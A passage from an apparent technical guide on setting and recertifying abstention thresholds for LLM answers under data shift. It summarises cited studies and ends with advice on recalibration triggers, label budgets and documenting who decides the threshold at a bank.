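Some methods keep a guarantee as the data change, but often by answering very little. Khosravi and Huo's method runs a betting test for each candidate threshold on every draft, including withheld ones, and uses the loosest threshold that has passed. It abstains on everything until one passes. Their tests included 16 settings, each run ten times, with medical or mathematics questions in an unfavourable order. The method never exceeded its cap, but it answered nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the cap in 135 of the 160 runs.

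The method did better when the researchers updated the model between rounds. In all 100 runs, across five sets of questions, it stayed within its cap and answered at least half the questions. But the caps ranged from 15% to 40%, too loose for most high-stakes uses.

The method assumes that an automatic check can evaluate every draft. If the result is immediate, the system could simply withhold the drafts that fail, so the method is more useful when the result arrives later, such as when staff review the day's drafts overnight.

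Kotte also tested a monitor that receives grades for all drafts. It met the cap in all 16 transfers where adaptive conformal inference mostly failed. On other data, where the cap was easier to meet, it answered 65% to 97% of queries.

SHIFT-JEV doesn't need a verdict on every draft. Saeed and colleagues certify one threshold on familiar data and use a stricter one for unfamiliar inputs. They tested two models, each trained three times, on nine kinds of shifted data.

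| Cap | Model | Shifted inputs answered | Tests over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 billion parameters | 33% | 4 of 27 |
| 10% | 4 billion parameters | 60% | 6 of 27 |
| 5% | 0.6 billion parameters | 0% | 0 of 27 |
| 5% | 4 billion parameters | 1.4% | 0 of 27 |

The two zeros at the 5% cap mean little, because the system answered almost nothing. The researchers don't claim a guarantee for unseen shifts.

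A deployer may also need to promise a minimum coverage, such as answering 60% of queries. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2026) studies when a system can guarantee both that minimum and a risk cap after the mix of queries changes. The method checks the cap on old graded examples, giving more weight to kinds of query that have become more common, and checks coverage on new ungraded queries. If it can't confirm both promises, it certifies no threshold.

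The method certified thresholds in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it was given the exact change in the query mix, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change. All the certified thresholds met both guarantees. In a test that moved from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, the method did not certify a threshold. It also assumes that the chance of error for each query stays the same, so it doesn't cover a model that becomes less accurate or facts that go out of date.

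### When to set a new threshold

The deployer should respond to any change that could affect the answers or their scores without waiting for an audit. Khosravi and Huo point out that updating a model changes both its scores and its errors, so a test calibrated on the old version no longer applies. The table lists the minimum work each change requires.

| Change | Why τ may be wrong | What the deployer needs |
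|---|---|---|
| New model version | Drafts and scores both change | Grades for new drafts |
| New prompt | Wording or reasoning can shift scores and errors | Grades for new drafts |
| New retrieval source | Some answers improve, and others rely on faulty or outdated documents | Grades for new drafts, checked against current facts |
| New user group or topic | Base error rate and query mix differ | Grades from that group |
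| New detector | The same score has a different meaning | New scores for stored drafts that already have grades |
| New costs, cap or staffing | The target has moved | A new calculation from existing grades |

Changing the detector takes little work if the deployer has kept graded drafts that weren't used to train the new one, because the drafts' correctness doesn't depend on the detector. If an outside supplier provides the model, the deployer should ask for a fixed version. Otherwise, the model may change without the deployer knowing.

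### How few labels may be enough

Refitting scores takes fewer grades than certifying a cap. Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, used 50 graded answers to recalibrate Llama 3 models on multiple-choice questions. The models' probabilities for their chosen options, p, clustered near 1, so the researchers spread them out with

x = log(1/(1 − p)),

which turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. They then fitted a logistic regression to x. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 when they fitted the regression to the original probabilities. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank only from 6.4 to 5.3 points. A small average gap doesn't ensure accuracy near the cutoff, and long answers may need more labels.

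If only the base error rate μ has changed, the deployer needs to estimate only that rate. Suppose the deployer checks 200 random drafts and estimates that μ has doubled to 27%, as in the earlier example, with a margin of about 6 points. The corrected threshold would be about 0.045, but could be anywhere from 0.034 to 0.062. That range is narrow enough to show that the old threshold is too loose. Before using this correction, though, the deployer needs evidence that the detector still ranks answers as well as it did before.

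An error cap is less reliable when certified on so few labels. Saeed and colleagues set new thresholds after further training, using a 10% error cap and 160 graded examples for each type of data. On one set of customer requests, the two models answered 45% and 67% of inputs, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. On financial news, they answered 1% and 7%, with error rates of 40% and 27%, and on bank customers' messages they answered nothing.

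### Who decides

The person who sets τ should be responsible for the harm from both errors and abstentions. At the bank, that is probably the head of the service. The engineers can report what each threshold would do, but they shouldn't decide alone how many wrong transfer limits to accept in exchange for a shorter queue.

A written record lets the next person check the decision. In the running example, the bank might record that it answers bands A and B because it considers an error ten times as bad as an abstention. The record would include the expected coverage of 70% and selective risk of 3.7%, with the date and size of the graded sample used to estimate them. It should also identify the versions of the model, prompt, detector, retrieval source and grading rules.

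The bank should also write down, before launch, what it will do if an audit finds a problem or an alarm goes off. For example, it might let the staff on duty lower τ or send every query to a person immediately, but require new grades and the service head's approval to raise τ.
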